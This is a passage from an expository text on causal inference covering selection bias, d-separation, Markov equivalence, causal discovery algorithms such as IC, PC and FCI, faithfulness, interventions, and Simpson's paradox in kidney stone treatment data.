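The graph needs arrows because of colliders. In a graph of plain lines, X and Y would be independent given a set of variables Z if every route between them passed through Z, so adding variables to Z could never make them dependent. *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 1988) lists this property among those that characterise undirected graphs. Rain and sprinklers violate it, because they are independent until we condition on their common effect.

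### Selection bias

A researcher can condition on a common effect without meaning to, as in the study that admitted only people with a certain blood pressure. In Pearl's example, a graduate school admits applicants who have either high grades or special musical talent. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 10% have high grades, 10% are musical, and the two attributes are independent. The school then admits 190 people: 10 with both attributes, 90 with only high grades and 90 with only musical talent. One in ten of the admitted students with high grades is musical, compared with all of those with lower grades. A survey of the students would find a strong negative correlation between grades and musical talent, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

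Statisticians call this selection bias, or Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946. The graph for the school is Grades → Admission ← Talent, and every record in the survey has the same value of Admission. Surveying more students would only measure the misleading correlation more precisely. Researchers can correct the bias by including rejected applicants, or by using sufficient knowledge of the admissions process to adjust for it.

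### d-separation

In a larger graph, two variables may have several paths between them, each with several junctions. Pearl's rule of d-separation (the *d* stands for "directional") combines the three cases. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains either

1. a chain A → M → B or a fork A ← M → B whose middle variable M is in Z, or
2. a collider A → M ← B such that neither M nor any descendant of M is in Z.

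Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. Blocking one junction on a path is enough to block that path.

Pearl illustrates the rule with a graph of five variables, in which the season influences both the rain and the sprinkler's schedule:

- Season → Rain and Season → Sprinkler
- Rain → Wet and Sprinkler → Wet
- Wet → Slippery

Two paths connect Rain with Sprinkler, one through a fork at Season and the other through a collider at Wet. Which of them are open depends on what we know.

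| Known variables | Rain ← Season → Sprinkler | Rain → Wet ← Sprinkler | Does the graph imply independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | open | blocked | no |
| Season | blocked | blocked | yes |
| Wet | open | open | no |
| Season and Wet | blocked | open | no |
| Season and Slippery | blocked | open | no |

In the last row, conditioning on Slippery opens the path through Wet because Slippery is a descendant of Wet, even though it is not on the path.

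The same variable can be a collider on one path and not on another. Every path from Season to Slippery ends with the arrow Wet → Slippery, so Wet is the middle of a chain, such as Rain → Wet → Slippery, and knowing Wet blocks the path. Once we know that the pavement is wet, the season is irrelevant to whether it is slippery. To make Season and Wet independent, we need to know both Rain and Sprinkler, because knowing only one leaves the path through the other open.

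Another test, from the statistician Steffen Lauritzen and colleagues, gives the same answers without requiring us to list paths. We keep only X, Y, the known variables and all their ancestors. We then link any two variables that share a child and turn the arrows into plain lines. X and Y are independent given the known variables if every route between them passes through a known variable. To test Rain and Sprinkler given Season, we drop Wet and Slippery, which leaves only the route through Season. If we also know Slippery, we must keep its ancestor Wet. Rain and Sprinkler then share a child, so we link them directly, and no known variable can block that link.

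The rule also determines which variables matter for predicting a given one. *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) shows that a variable is independent of all the others in the graph once its parents, its children and its children's other parents are known. For Rain these are Season, Wet and Sprinkler. Sprinkler is included because knowing Wet makes it informative about Rain. Someone who knows all three can't predict Rain any better by checking whether the pavement is slippery.

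### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems connect d-separation with probabilities. Verma and Pearl proved that the rule is sound, meaning that if Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that satisfies the causal Markov condition for the graph. Their proof adds the variables one at a time in causal order and uses only the first four axioms, much like the derivation for the grill. It therefore also covers other kinds of irrelevance that obey these axioms, such as certain dependencies between the columns of a database. Soundness makes the graph testable. If rain and sprinkler turn out to be dependent within a single season, and the sample is neither selected nor too small, then the graph is wrong.

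Geiger and Pearl (1988), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, proved that the rule is also complete. If Z does not d-separate X from Y, then at least one distribution that fits the graph makes them dependent given Z. Any rule that inferred more independences from the arrows alone would therefore sometimes be wrong. The proof takes an open path and deletes every arrow not needed to keep it open. It then gives the variables a joint normal distribution in which two variables have correlation ρˡ if a collider-free path of l arrows connects them, and 0 otherwise. This distribution has all the independences the graph implies, but the ends of the open path are dependent given Z.

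Each such distribution is only guaranteed to have one of the dependences. To get all the dependences in one distribution, Geiger and Pearl draw from each distribution separately and let each variable's new value be the list of its values in those draws. An independence holds for the lists only if it holds in every original distribution. So for every graph there is a distribution whose independences are exactly those implied by d-separation.

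Completeness does not guarantee that variables connected by an open path are dependent in the data at hand. The graph for the coins is Coin 1 → Bell ← Coin 2, yet with fair coins the bell is independent of either coin alone. No graph shows exactly the independences of this example, since a graph without arrows would wrongly imply that all three variables are jointly independent. But the extra independences require perfectly fair coins. If the second coin lands heads with probability 0.51, the bell rings with probability 0.51 when the first coin shows heads and 0.49 when it shows tails. Meek (1995), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, proved that almost all discrete distributions that fit a given graph have no extra independences. This is the main argument for assuming faithfulness.

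A more ordinary source of extra independences is a variable whose parents completely determine its value. In the numerical example, the rain and the sprinkler determine whether the pavement is wet. Given those two, Wet is independent of Slippery, despite the arrow between them. For such cases, Geiger, Verma and Pearl extended the rule so that a path is also blocked at any variable that the known variables determine.

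Both theorems concern a single graph, for which an algorithm can test d-separation in time proportional to the number of arrows. *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (Li, 2024) considers two experts who draw different graphs for the same variables and are both right about the independences. The independences from the two graphs can together imply new ones, so pooling them is not enough. Li proved that no algorithm can always decide whether two graphs jointly imply a given independence.

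### Graphs that imply the same independences

Different graphs can also imply exactly the same independences, in which case they are called Markov equivalent. Take three variables with links A – B and B – C but no link between A and C. The arrows can point in four ways:

| Graph | A and C | A and C given B |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | dependent | independent |
| A ← B ← C | dependent | independent |
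| A ← B → C | dependent | independent |
| A → B ← C | independent | dependent |

The two chains and the fork fit the same distributions, so observational data cannot distinguish them, as the barometer example illustrated. In general, P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B), so the product for the chain A → B → C can be rewritten as the product for the fork. Observational data can distinguish the collider from all three if faithfulness holds.

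Verma and Pearl extended this to graphs of any size in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (1990). Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders with unlinked parents. No set of other variables d-separates two linked variables, but two unlinked variables are always d-separated by the parents of whichever comes later in the causal order, so equivalent graphs must have the same links. Suppose that A and C are both linked to B but not to each other, and that a set S d-separates them. As Verma and Pearl point out in *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies Has a Causal Explanation* (1992), S cannot contain B if B is a collider, since knowing B would open the path. If B is the middle of a chain or a fork, S must contain it, so the independences determine whether B is a collider.

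This test fails if A and C are directly linked, because then no set of variables separates them. The six acyclic graphs that link every pair of three variables are all equivalent, since none of them implies any independence.

In the pavement graph, Rain and Sprinkler are unlinked parents of Wet, so their arrows have to point towards Wet. The arrow from Wet to Slippery is also fixed, because reversing it would create new colliders at Wet. We can reverse either of the arrows from Season to Rain and Sprinkler, but not both, because that would make Season a collider. Of the 28 ways to direct the five links without a cycle, only three imply the same independences as the original graph, and they agree on three of the five arrows. In one of the three, rain influences the season, and observational data on these five variables can't rule that graph out.

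## When can observation alone show that one thing causes another?

The three graphs that fit the pavement data equally well differ in the arrows involving the season, but in all of them rain and the sprinkler wet the pavement, and the wet pavement becomes slippery. In 1991 Pearl and Verma proposed that data warrant a causal claim if the claim holds in every one of the simplest models that fit the data, including models with hidden common causes.

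Pearl's chapter *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (2009) traces the approach to 1987, when George Rebane and Pearl showed how to recover causes from data without timing information, as long as the graph was a tree. Pearl's group at UCLA and the group at Carnegie Mellon then developed almost identical algorithms that didn't require a tree. A third group, at Stanford, gave each candidate graph a prior probability and used the data to update it.

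### Simplicity and faithfulness

Fitting the data is not enough to justify a graph, because a graph with an arrow between every two variables implies no independences and so fits any data. Pearl and Verma therefore compare graphs by the distributions they can produce. Graph G is simpler than graph H if, with suitable equations and disturbances, H can produce every distribution that G can, but G cannot produce every distribution that H can. The number of arrows or parameters does not matter. A graph is minimal if it fits the data and no simpler graph does. A minimal graph is preferable because it rules out more possible data while still fitting the data we have.

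In Pearl and Verma's example, a survey records whether each person has a cold, has hay fever, sneezes, and wipes their nose. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that colds and hay fever are independent and each has probability 0.5. People sneeze with probability 0.9 if they have either condition and 0.1 otherwise. They wipe their nose with probability 0.9 if they sneeze and 0.1 otherwise. The graph is Cold → Sneezing ← Hay fever, with another arrow from Sneezing to Wiping. It implies that colds and hay fever are independent, and that neither gives any information about wiping once we know whether the person sneezes.

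A much stranger graph also fits the survey: wiping causes sneezing, sneezing causes both colds and hay fever, and colds influence hay fever. Suppose people with a cold have hay fever with probability 0.5, while people without a cold have it with probability 0.9 if they sneeze and 0.1 if they do not. If exactly half of the people without a cold sneeze, their average probability of hay fever is also 0.5, so colds and hay fever are uncorrelated. If 60% of them sneezed, the average would be 0.58, and colds and hay fever would be correlated. The sensible graph is simpler because it cannot produce this correlation, whereas the strange one can.

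Faithfulness gives us a reason to expect the graph we prefer for its minimality to be true. If the strange graph were true, the survey would contain an independence that the graph does not imply, which faithfulness rules out. Pearl calls the assumption stability, because such an accidental independence disappears when one of the probabilities changes slightly. He compares it to a picture of a chair. A second chair could be hidden exactly behind the first, but a small change in the viewing angle would reveal it. If faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes, the minimal graphs are all Markov equivalent and the true graph is one of them.

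### The IC algorithm

Pearl and Verma's procedure for finding these graphs is called IC, for "inductive causation". It has three steps:

1. For each pair of variables, look for a set of other variables, possibly empty, that makes the two independent. If there is no such set, link them.
2. For each unlinked pair A and B with a common neighbour C, check whether C is in the set that separated A from B. If it is not, C is a collider, so direct the links as A → C ← B.
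3. Direct as many of the remaining links as possible without creating a cycle or a new collider with unlinked parents.

In the survey, step 1 links sneezing to each of the other three variables and leaves those three unlinked to one another. Colds and hay fever are independent without any other information, so the set that separates them is empty. That set does not contain sneezing, so step 2 points the arrows from both colds and hay fever to sneezing. As with rain and the sprinkler, the two causes become dependent once we know whether their effect occurred. Among people who sneeze, the probability of a cold is 0.5 for those with hay fever and 0.9 for those without.

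This leaves the direction of the link between sneezing and wiping. If wiping caused sneezing, the arrows from colds and wiping would both point at sneezing, and colds and wiping would be independent. But people with a cold wipe their nose with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and people without one with probability 0.5. The arrow must therefore run from sneezing to wiping.

### Could a hidden cause explain the data?

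This version of IC assumes that the variables have no hidden common causes. Suppose instead that sneezing does not affect wiping, and that an airborne irritant, which the survey did not record, causes both. The irritant is present with probability 0.5, independently of colds and hay fever. People sneeze with probability 0.9 if they have a cold or hay fever or if the irritant is present, and 0.1 otherwise. They wipe their nose with probability 0.9 if the irritant is present, and 0.1 otherwise.

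| Probability of wiping | Sneezing causes wiping | Hidden irritant causes both |
|---|---|---|
| People with a cold | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| People without a cold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| People who sneeze, with a cold | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| People who sneeze, without a cold | 0.90 | 0.61 |

If sneezing causes wiping, colds and wiping are dependent, but they become independent once we know whether a person sneezes. If the irritant causes both sneezing and wiping, colds and wiping are independent until we know whether a person sneezes. They then become dependent, because someone who sneezes without a cold is more likely to have been exposed to the irritant, and so to wipe. If sneezing causes wiping and the irritant also influences both, colds and wiping are dependent whether or not we know about the sneezing. The survey shows the first pattern, so we can still infer that sneezing causes wiping when we allow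 for hidden causes.

The survey supports the claim that sneezing makes people wipe their nose, but it does not establish that colds make them sneeze. A hidden infection could cause both sneezing and the other symptoms by which people recognise a cold, while the cold itself had no effect on sneezing. Colds and hay fever would still be independent, and sneezing would still screen off colds from wiping. To establish that colds cause sneezing, the survey would also have to measure a variable, such as contact with an infected colleague, that is related to sneezing only through colds.

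### Potential causes, genuine causes and spurious associations

Pearl and Verma turned this reasoning into definitions that refer only to dependence and independence. A context is a set of other measured variables with fixed values, and the set may be empty. X is a potential cause of Y if

1. X and Y are dependent in every context; and
2. there is a variable Z and a context S in which Z is independent of X but dependent on Y.

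Colds are a potential cause of sneezing, with hay fever as Z and an empty context. If sneezing caused colds, hay fever would be associated with colds, and it isn't. This rules out sneezing as a cause of colds, but leaves open whether colds cause sneezing or a hidden variable causes both.

X is a genuine cause of Y if X and Y are dependent in every context and there is a variable Z and a context S such that

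1. Z is a potential cause of X;
2. Z and Y are dependent given S; and
3. Z and Y are independent given S and X together.

If we take colds as Z, sneezing meets these conditions for being a cause of wiping. X also counts as a genuine cause of Y if a chain of genuine causes leads from X to Y.

Observation can also establish that an association is spurious. X and Y are spuriously associated if they are dependent in some context and there are two other variables, Z₁ and Z₂, such that

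1. Z₁ is dependent on X and independent of Y in some context; and
2. Z₂ is dependent on Y and independent of X in some context.

Suppose that nobody has recorded the air pressure in the barometer and storm example. Some barometers have sticky needles, which affects the readings but is not associated with storms. If a falling barometer caused storms, stickiness would be associated with them, so a falling barometer does not cause storms. Humidity affects storms but is not associated with the readings, as it would be if storms made barometers fall, so storms do not cause the readings either. A hidden common cause must therefore account for the association between readings and storms, although the records do not identify it.

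Many associations fall into none of these categories. *Pearls of Causality #9* (2021), a blog post that explains the definitions, calls a potential cause spurious if it fails the test for a genuine cause. However, failing the test may only mean that nobody has measured a suitable Z. Colds fail the test in the survey, yet the data contain no evidence that their association with sneezing is spurious.

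The tests are easier to pass when we know the order of events. X is then a genuine cause of Y if X comes before Y and some still earlier variable Z is dependent on Y in a context of earlier variables, but independent once we also know X. Suppose contact with a sick colleague on Monday predicts sneezing on Wednesday, but no longer does so once we know who had a cold on Tuesday. Then colds cause sneezing, and we don't need to show separately that the contact is a potential cause of the cold.

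### Algorithms for larger problems

In its first step, IC may have to try every set of other variables for every pair. With 90 variables that is 2⁸⁸ sets per pair, far more than any computer could test. The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour named after their first names, avoids most of this work. It starts with a link between every two variables and removes the links between pairs that are independent without conditioning on anything. It then conditions on one variable at a time, then on two, and so on, choosing only from variables still linked to one of the pair. Each removal leaves fewer sets to try. PC then finds the colliders and directs the other links much as IC does.

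*Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables* (Spirtes, 1991) reports running PC on up to 90 variables when the graph had few links, although about 20% of the arrowheads in comparable simulations were false additions. Spirtes also found an error in Pearl and Verma's treatment of hidden variables. They had claimed that a chain of arrows in an algorithm's output shows a real causal influence whenever each variable that starts an arrow also has an arrowhead pointing at it. Spirtes constructed a graph with one hidden variable for which the output contains such an arrow from X to Z, even though X does not influence Z. The claim holds if no arrow in the chain belongs to a triangle of three mutually linked variables, as none does in the survey. Spirtes also proved that if every path from X to Y in the output contains an arrowhead pointing back towards X, then X does not cause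 Y, whatever the hidden variables are.

FCI ("fast causal inference") extends PC to hidden common causes. It puts a separate mark at each end of a link. In the survey, the link between colds and sneezing has an arrowhead at sneezing, because sneezing does not cause colds. It has a circle at colds, because colds may or may not cause sneezing. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, apply the same kind of reasoning to selected samples, such as the graduate school's students. They assume that every independence in the selected group reflects the structure of the graph, rather than one particular choice of probabilities.

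### Using the shape of the equations

None of these algorithms can find the direction of a single link between two variables, since X → Y and X ← Y imply the same independences. Other methods use more of the distribution than its independences. The earlier equation Y = X + U can be reversed to give X = ½Y + W, where W = ½X − ½U. W is independent of Y if X and U are normally distributed.

Now suppose that X and U are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. W is still uncorrelated with Y, but no longer independent of it. If Y is close to 2, both X and U must be close to 1, so W is close to 0. If Y is 1, W can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Only the equation from X to Y has a disturbance independent of its cause. In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved that this difference can be used to identify a whole causal graph, provided that the equations are linear, the disturbances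 are independent, and at most one disturbance is normally distributed.

Curved relationships can also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose Y = X³ + U, where U has the same spread for every X. The curve is nearly flat around X = 0 and steep further out, so a value of Y near zero is compatible with a wide range of X values, while a large value of Y leaves only a narrow range. If we instead model X as a function of Y plus a disturbance, the spread of that disturbance therefore depends on Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed in 2009 that we can recover the direction for almost all nonlinear functions with an added disturbance. Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen showed that this is also possible when the measuring instrument distorts Y, except in five special cases.

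Researchers apply these methods by fitting an equation in each direction and checking which one leaves a remainder independent of the supposed cause. The conclusion depends on the assumed form of the equations. If the variables are discrete and the functions are unrestricted, or if the equations are linear with normal disturbances, researchers can learn no more than the set of Markov equivalent graphs. A hidden common cause would also undermine the basic versions, because they require the disturbances to be independent.

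### Are unfaithful systems rare?

PC and FCI rely on faithfulness, and a violation can make them reverse an arrow. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives the example of a window, a heating system and the temperature of a room. Suppose opening the window cools the room by 2 degrees but also makes the heating warm it by 2 degrees. The two effects cancel, so window and temperature are independent. Heating and temperature are still correlated, because the heating also varies for other reasons. Since window and temperature are independent without conditioning on the heating, PC would conclude that the graph is Window → Heating ← Temperature, which reverses the true arrow from heating to temperature.

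The usual defence is that such perfect cancellation is infinitely unlikely. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, illustrate it with three variables:

- X₁ = ε₁
- X₂ = aX₁ + ε₂
- X₃ = bX₁ + cX₂ + ε₃

Here the three disturbances ε are independent, normal and of variance 1. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is b + ac, where b comes from the direct path and ac from the path through X₂. X₁ and X₃ are therefore independent only if b = −ac. In a cube with coordinates a, b and c, this equation describes a curved surface, which has no volume, so a point chosen at random from the cube has probability zero of lying on it. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that such exact cancellations have probability zero in all linear models with normal disturbances, and Meek proved a similar result for discrete variables.

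Boeken and colleagues prove a related result without restricting the form of the distribution. Among the distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given graph, every unfaithful one has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and any distribution close enough to a faithful one is also faithful. Under some regularity conditions, this implies that PC and FCI can be made consistent for typical models, meaning that the probability of an error approaches zero as the sample grows.

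This leaves open how large the sample has to be. In 2003 James Robins and colleagues showed that no sample size is large enough for all faithful distributions, because at any size some faithful distribution is too close to an unfaithful one for the sample to distinguish them. PC is therefore pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent. It will find the right graph as the sample grows, but researchers cannot put a limit on the probability of error in the sample they have.

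### Near-violations

Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, show that a stronger assumption restores the guarantee. For jointly normal variables, they require every correlation that the graph does not set to zero, including correlations conditional on other variables, to be larger than some fixed number λ. They consider an assumption of this kind close to necessary without substantial background knowledge.

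The argument about volumes no longer helps, because this assumption excludes a layer around each surface, and a layer has volume. Uhler and colleagues suppose that each coefficient is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and calculate lower bounds on the share of models that are excluded because some relevant correlation is within λ of zero. For a tree with p variables, the share is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1). The table applies their formulas to ten variables, counting only the correlations that matter to PC. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.1 from zero takes about 400 observations, and distinguishing one of 0.01 takes about 40,000.

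| Graph of ten variables | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | at least 9% | at least 61% |
| Single ring, ignoring the direction of arrows | at least 25% | at least 95% |
| One cause and one effect, joined by eight intermediate variables | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The figures in the last row are high because the eight intermediate variables create many paths between cause and effect, and the effects along different combinations of these paths can nearly cancel. In a tree, only one path connects any two variables, so nothing can cancel, and the near-violations come from weak links. Uhler and colleagues compare this to ordinary regression, which also misses small effects.

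The percentages depend on the assumption that all coefficients in the range are equally likely. If the coefficients could range from −10 to 10, the formulas would give the same results for λ = 0.1 as they now do for λ = 0.01. Nobody knows how strong causal effects typically are in nature, so the figures do not measure how often PC fails in practice. But they undermine the argument from probability zero, which also relies on coefficients being drawn at random.

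### Systems that cancel effects by design

The coefficients in a thermostat are not random, because engineers choose them so that the effects cancel. Evolution has done much the same for body temperature and blood sugar. If the window's effect changed to 3 degrees, a good controller would adjust the heating to match. The independence would then survive changes in the mechanism, contrary to Pearl's argument from stability.

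A contributor to the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* points out that control systems often show almost no correlation between directly connected variables, and large correlations between variables that are not directly connected. Such systems are common in biology, society and technology. They also tend to contain feedback, as when a room's temperature controls the heating that warms it. A graph without cycles can represent this feedback only if it treats the temperature at each moment as a separate variable.

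This objection is hard to answer in general, but some violations can be detected. Suppose the true graph is X → Y ← Z, and X and Z happen to be independent whether or not we condition on Y. No acyclic graph has exactly these independences, so a researcher will notice that something is wrong. The example of the window and the heating is more troublesome because its independences fit a false graph perfectly.

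### Weaker assumptions

The best way to resolve the window example is to know the order of events. If the window opens before the heating responds, and the heating comes on before the temperature changes, we need only check which earlier variables each later one depends on when the other earlier ones are held fixed. Among days with the same amount of heating, rooms with an open window are 2 degrees colder, so the window has a direct effect on temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a theorem by Pearl that the data determine the whole graph if the order is known, nothing is hidden and every combination of values has a positive probability. Beyond these conditions and the Markov condition, the theorem requires only that no arrow is superfluous, which is a much weaker assumption than faithfulness.

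If the order is unknown, part of faithfulness may still be enough. Adjacency-faithfulness requires only that a direct cause and its effect be dependent whichever other variables are conditioned on. Conservative PC, a version of the PC algorithm, uses this assumption to find the links. It then looks at all the sets that separate the ends of each three-variable path. If some of these sets contain the middle variable and others do not, it leaves the path undirected, which prevents some errors in direction. It does not help with the window, because adjacency-faithfulness itself fails there.

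Other methods score each graph on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, instead of testing independences one by one. Their consistency guarantees do not require strong faithfulness, but they do require another condition, and Uhler and colleagues say it is not easy to establish how the two conditions are related.

### Deterministic and redefined variables

Faithfulness also fails when one variable is a function of another. In the example of income in pounds and in pence, once one figure is known, the other adds no information about the tax bill. IC would therefore remove the links between the bill and both figures, leaving it unconnected to income. Few researchers would record income twice, but in other cases it is less obvious which variables to use.

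Scott Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) starts from the set of possible outcomes instead of a list of variables. Any way of dividing the outcomes into groups counts as a variable. A factored set is a set of outcomes together with basic variables, called factors, chosen so that each combination of their values gives exactly one outcome. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. X comes before Y if X's history is contained in Y's, and the two are "orthogonal" if their histories share no factors.

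Suppose a noisy line carries a single bit, which is 1 with probability 0.9, and flips it with probability 0.1. We know how often each combination of bits occurs at the two ends, but not which end is the sender's. The two bits are dependent, so IC can link them but cannot direct the link. But we can define a third variable, the error, which records whether the bits differ. They differ 10% of the time whether the sent bit is 1 or 0, but about 1% of the time when the received bit is 1 and 50% of the time when it is 0. The error is therefore independent of the sent bit but not of the received bit. In Garrabrant's theory, the sent bit and the error are factors and the received bit depends on both, so the sent bit comes first.

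If someone had recorded errors as a variable, IC would have found the collider Sent → Received ← Error. Garrabrant adds a systematic way to consider variables that nobody thought to record. He also proves a counterpart of the theorems on d-separation: two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent. This holds even if some variables are functions of others.

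Garrabrant's inferences still need a form of faithfulness. The received bit could have come first, with an error rate that depended on it in exactly the way that makes errors independent of the other bit. The reasoning resembles that of the additive-noise methods, in which the inferred direction is also the one that makes the disturbance independent of the cause. The theory applies to exact probabilities over finitely many outcomes, so a researcher with a finite sample would face the same difficulty with near-violations of faithfulness as before.

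### "No causes in, no causes out"

Nancy Cartwright summarises the limits of causal inference as "no causes in, no causes out". Pearl (2018) endorses this slogan in *Can DAGs Do the Un-doable?*, even though a theory that infers causes from a survey of colds and sneezing seems to refute it. He offers a proof. Suppose someone has a criterion for concluding, from a probability distribution alone, that X causes Y. One can always draw a graph with the arrow reversed, add hidden variables, link every variable to every other, and adjust the probabilities until the model fits the distribution perfectly. The criterion cannot distinguish this model from the original, so it must rely on something outside the distribution.

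The theory of inferred causation supplements the data with an assumption called faithfulness. Pearl calls an assumption statistical if it can be expressed in terms of the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal if it cannot. Faithfulness relates the distribution to the graph that produced it, so Pearl counts it as a causal assumption, though a mild one. He says the same of assuming additive and non-normal disturbances, which concerns how nature generates the data. Without faithfulness, the survey could not rule out the graph in which nose-wiping causes sneezing and sneezing causes colds.

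The slogan is therefore correct if it means that we must make some causal assumption, but wrong if it means that we must know particular causes before we can discover others. IC would give the same answer if the four variables had meaningless names. It assumes only general principles about how causes produce probabilities, and derives a specific causal conclusion from these and the data. Whether the principles are reasonable depends on the subject. They are easier to defend for a survey of sneezing than for the temperature of a heated room.

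## How is the effect of an intervention worked out from observations?

Researchers can use a causal graph, whether it comes from background knowledge or from an algorithm such as PC, to predict what would happen if somebody changed part of the system. If a child pushes the barometer's needle down, this won't bring on a storm, although storms often follow when the needle drops by itself. A structural causal model captures the difference by treating an intervention as a change to one equation.

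### Replacing an equation

The intervention do(X = x) sets X to x from outside the model by replacing the equation for X with X = x. It leaves all the other equations and the distribution of the disturbances unchanged. In the graph, it removes every arrow that points into X. In the barometer model, do(B = 1) replaces the barometer's equation with B = 1 and leaves those for the pressure and the storm as they were. A storm is therefore as likely as on any other day, with P(S=1 | do(B=1)) = 0.26, whereas observing B = 1 gives P(S=1 | B=1) = 0.65. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the notation misleading, because do(B=1) refers to the distribution that the altered model produces, not to an event in the original model. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) recounts that the econometricians Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed "wiping out" equations in this way in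 1960.

We can do the same calculation without knowing the equations. If the disturbances are independent, each factor in the product rule for the joint distribution depends only on one variable's equation and disturbance. An intervention on X leaves these alone for every other variable, so the other factors stay the same. The factor for X becomes 1 for the chosen value and 0 for any other. For all combinations of values in which X = x, this gives

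P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X=x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ) over all variables except X.

This formula is called the truncated factorisation. For the barometer, it gives P(A, S | do(B=1)) = P(A) × P(S | A), so pushing the needle leaves the probability of a fall in pressure at 0.2. If we condition on B = 1 instead, we keep the factor P(B=1 | A) and divide by P(B=1), which raises that probability to 0.69.

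The answer depends on the graph as well as the data. In the rival chain B → A → S, no arrow points into the barometer, so forcing the needle down would give the same probability of a storm as seeing it fall, 0.65. Both models fit the weather records perfectly, but pushing the needle down every morning for a few months could show which one was wrong.

The truncated factorisation also leads to a formula that researchers can apply to data. Let T stand for the parents of X. Leaving out the factor P(x | t) is the same as dividing the joint probability by it, which leaves P(t) times the probability of everything else given x and t. Adding up over all the variables except Y gives

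P(y | do(x)) = Σₜ P(y | x, t) × P(t),

where Σₜ means the sum over all values t of the parents. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) is the same sum with P(t | x) in place of P(t). So if we observe everyone who has X = x, we see the mix of parents' values that tends to go with x, whereas an intervention gives x to the whole population.

### Bananas and migraines

Philosophers disagree about which of the two probabilities should guide a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with a story that uses the same numbers as the barometer example. On any day, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency with probability 0.2. The deficiency makes her eat a banana with probability 0.9 and gives her a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days, each of these has probability 0.1. She cannot feel the deficiency, and she notices no craving because she grabs whatever food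 is at hand on her way to work. A banana is worth 1 unit to her and a migraine is worth −20. Should she eat a banana this morning?

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. It weighs each outcome by its probability given the act:

- Eating: 1 − 20 × P(migraine | banana) = 1 − 20 × 0.65, or about −12
- Abstaining: 0 − 20 × P(migraine | no banana) = −20 × 0.12, or about −2.4

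On this theory Cheryl should leave the banana. Many philosophers find this bad advice, because bananas do not cause migraines and avoiding them will not prevent one. Causal decision theory weighs outcomes by what the act would bring about. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that we can do this by treating the act as an intervention. The probability of a migraine is then 0.26 whatever she does:

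- Eating: 1 − 20 × 0.26 = −4.2
- Abstaining: 0 − 20 × 0.26 = −5.2

Cheryl gains one unit by eating the banana.

A defender of evidential decision theory can reply that Cheryl has used the wrong probabilities. If she knows she is intervening, she will not believe that a deficiency is influencing her choice this morning, so she should drop the arrow from deficiency to banana. Without that arrow, eating the banana is no evidence of a migraine. Both theories then give −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for not eating, so both recommend eating. The encyclopedia suggests that Huw Price's 1986 defence of evidential decision theory can be reconstructed in this way.

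Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the deficiency works. The figure of 0.65 comes from mornings when Cheryl ate without thinking. If she now stops to deliberate, and her decision depends only on her reasons, those mornings are poor evidence about this one. But a deficiency might influence her deliberation, perhaps by making bananas seem a better idea. Her decision would then still be evidence of a migraine, and the theories would disagree again. To remove the disagreement, a defender would need to explain why people who deliberate must always regard their choices as free of such influences.

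### Kidney stones and Simpson's paradox

Doctors who compare treatments face a similar problem, because the patients' condition influences which treatment they receive. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery*, compared several ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones had gone or were smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients, and a form of keyhole surgery in 83%. Bottou, in *Confounding*, also gives the results by the size of the stones:

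| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, although Pearl says Karl Pearson had come across it in 1899. It happened here because doctors tried to avoid open surgery, with its risk of complications, unless the stones were very large. Large stones are harder to treat, and they accounted for three quarters of the open operations but less than a quarter of the keyhole operations.

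If stone size is the only common cause of treatment and success, it is the one parent of treatment that we need to adjust for. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%). The adjustment formula gives

- P(success | do(open surgery)) = 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73, or about 0.83;
- P(success | do(keyhole surgery)) = 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69, or about 0.78.

The adjusted figures happen to be almost exactly the pooled figures with the two swapped. But the gap of about 5 points is not large for a study of this size, since chance alone would typically shift it by about 3 points.

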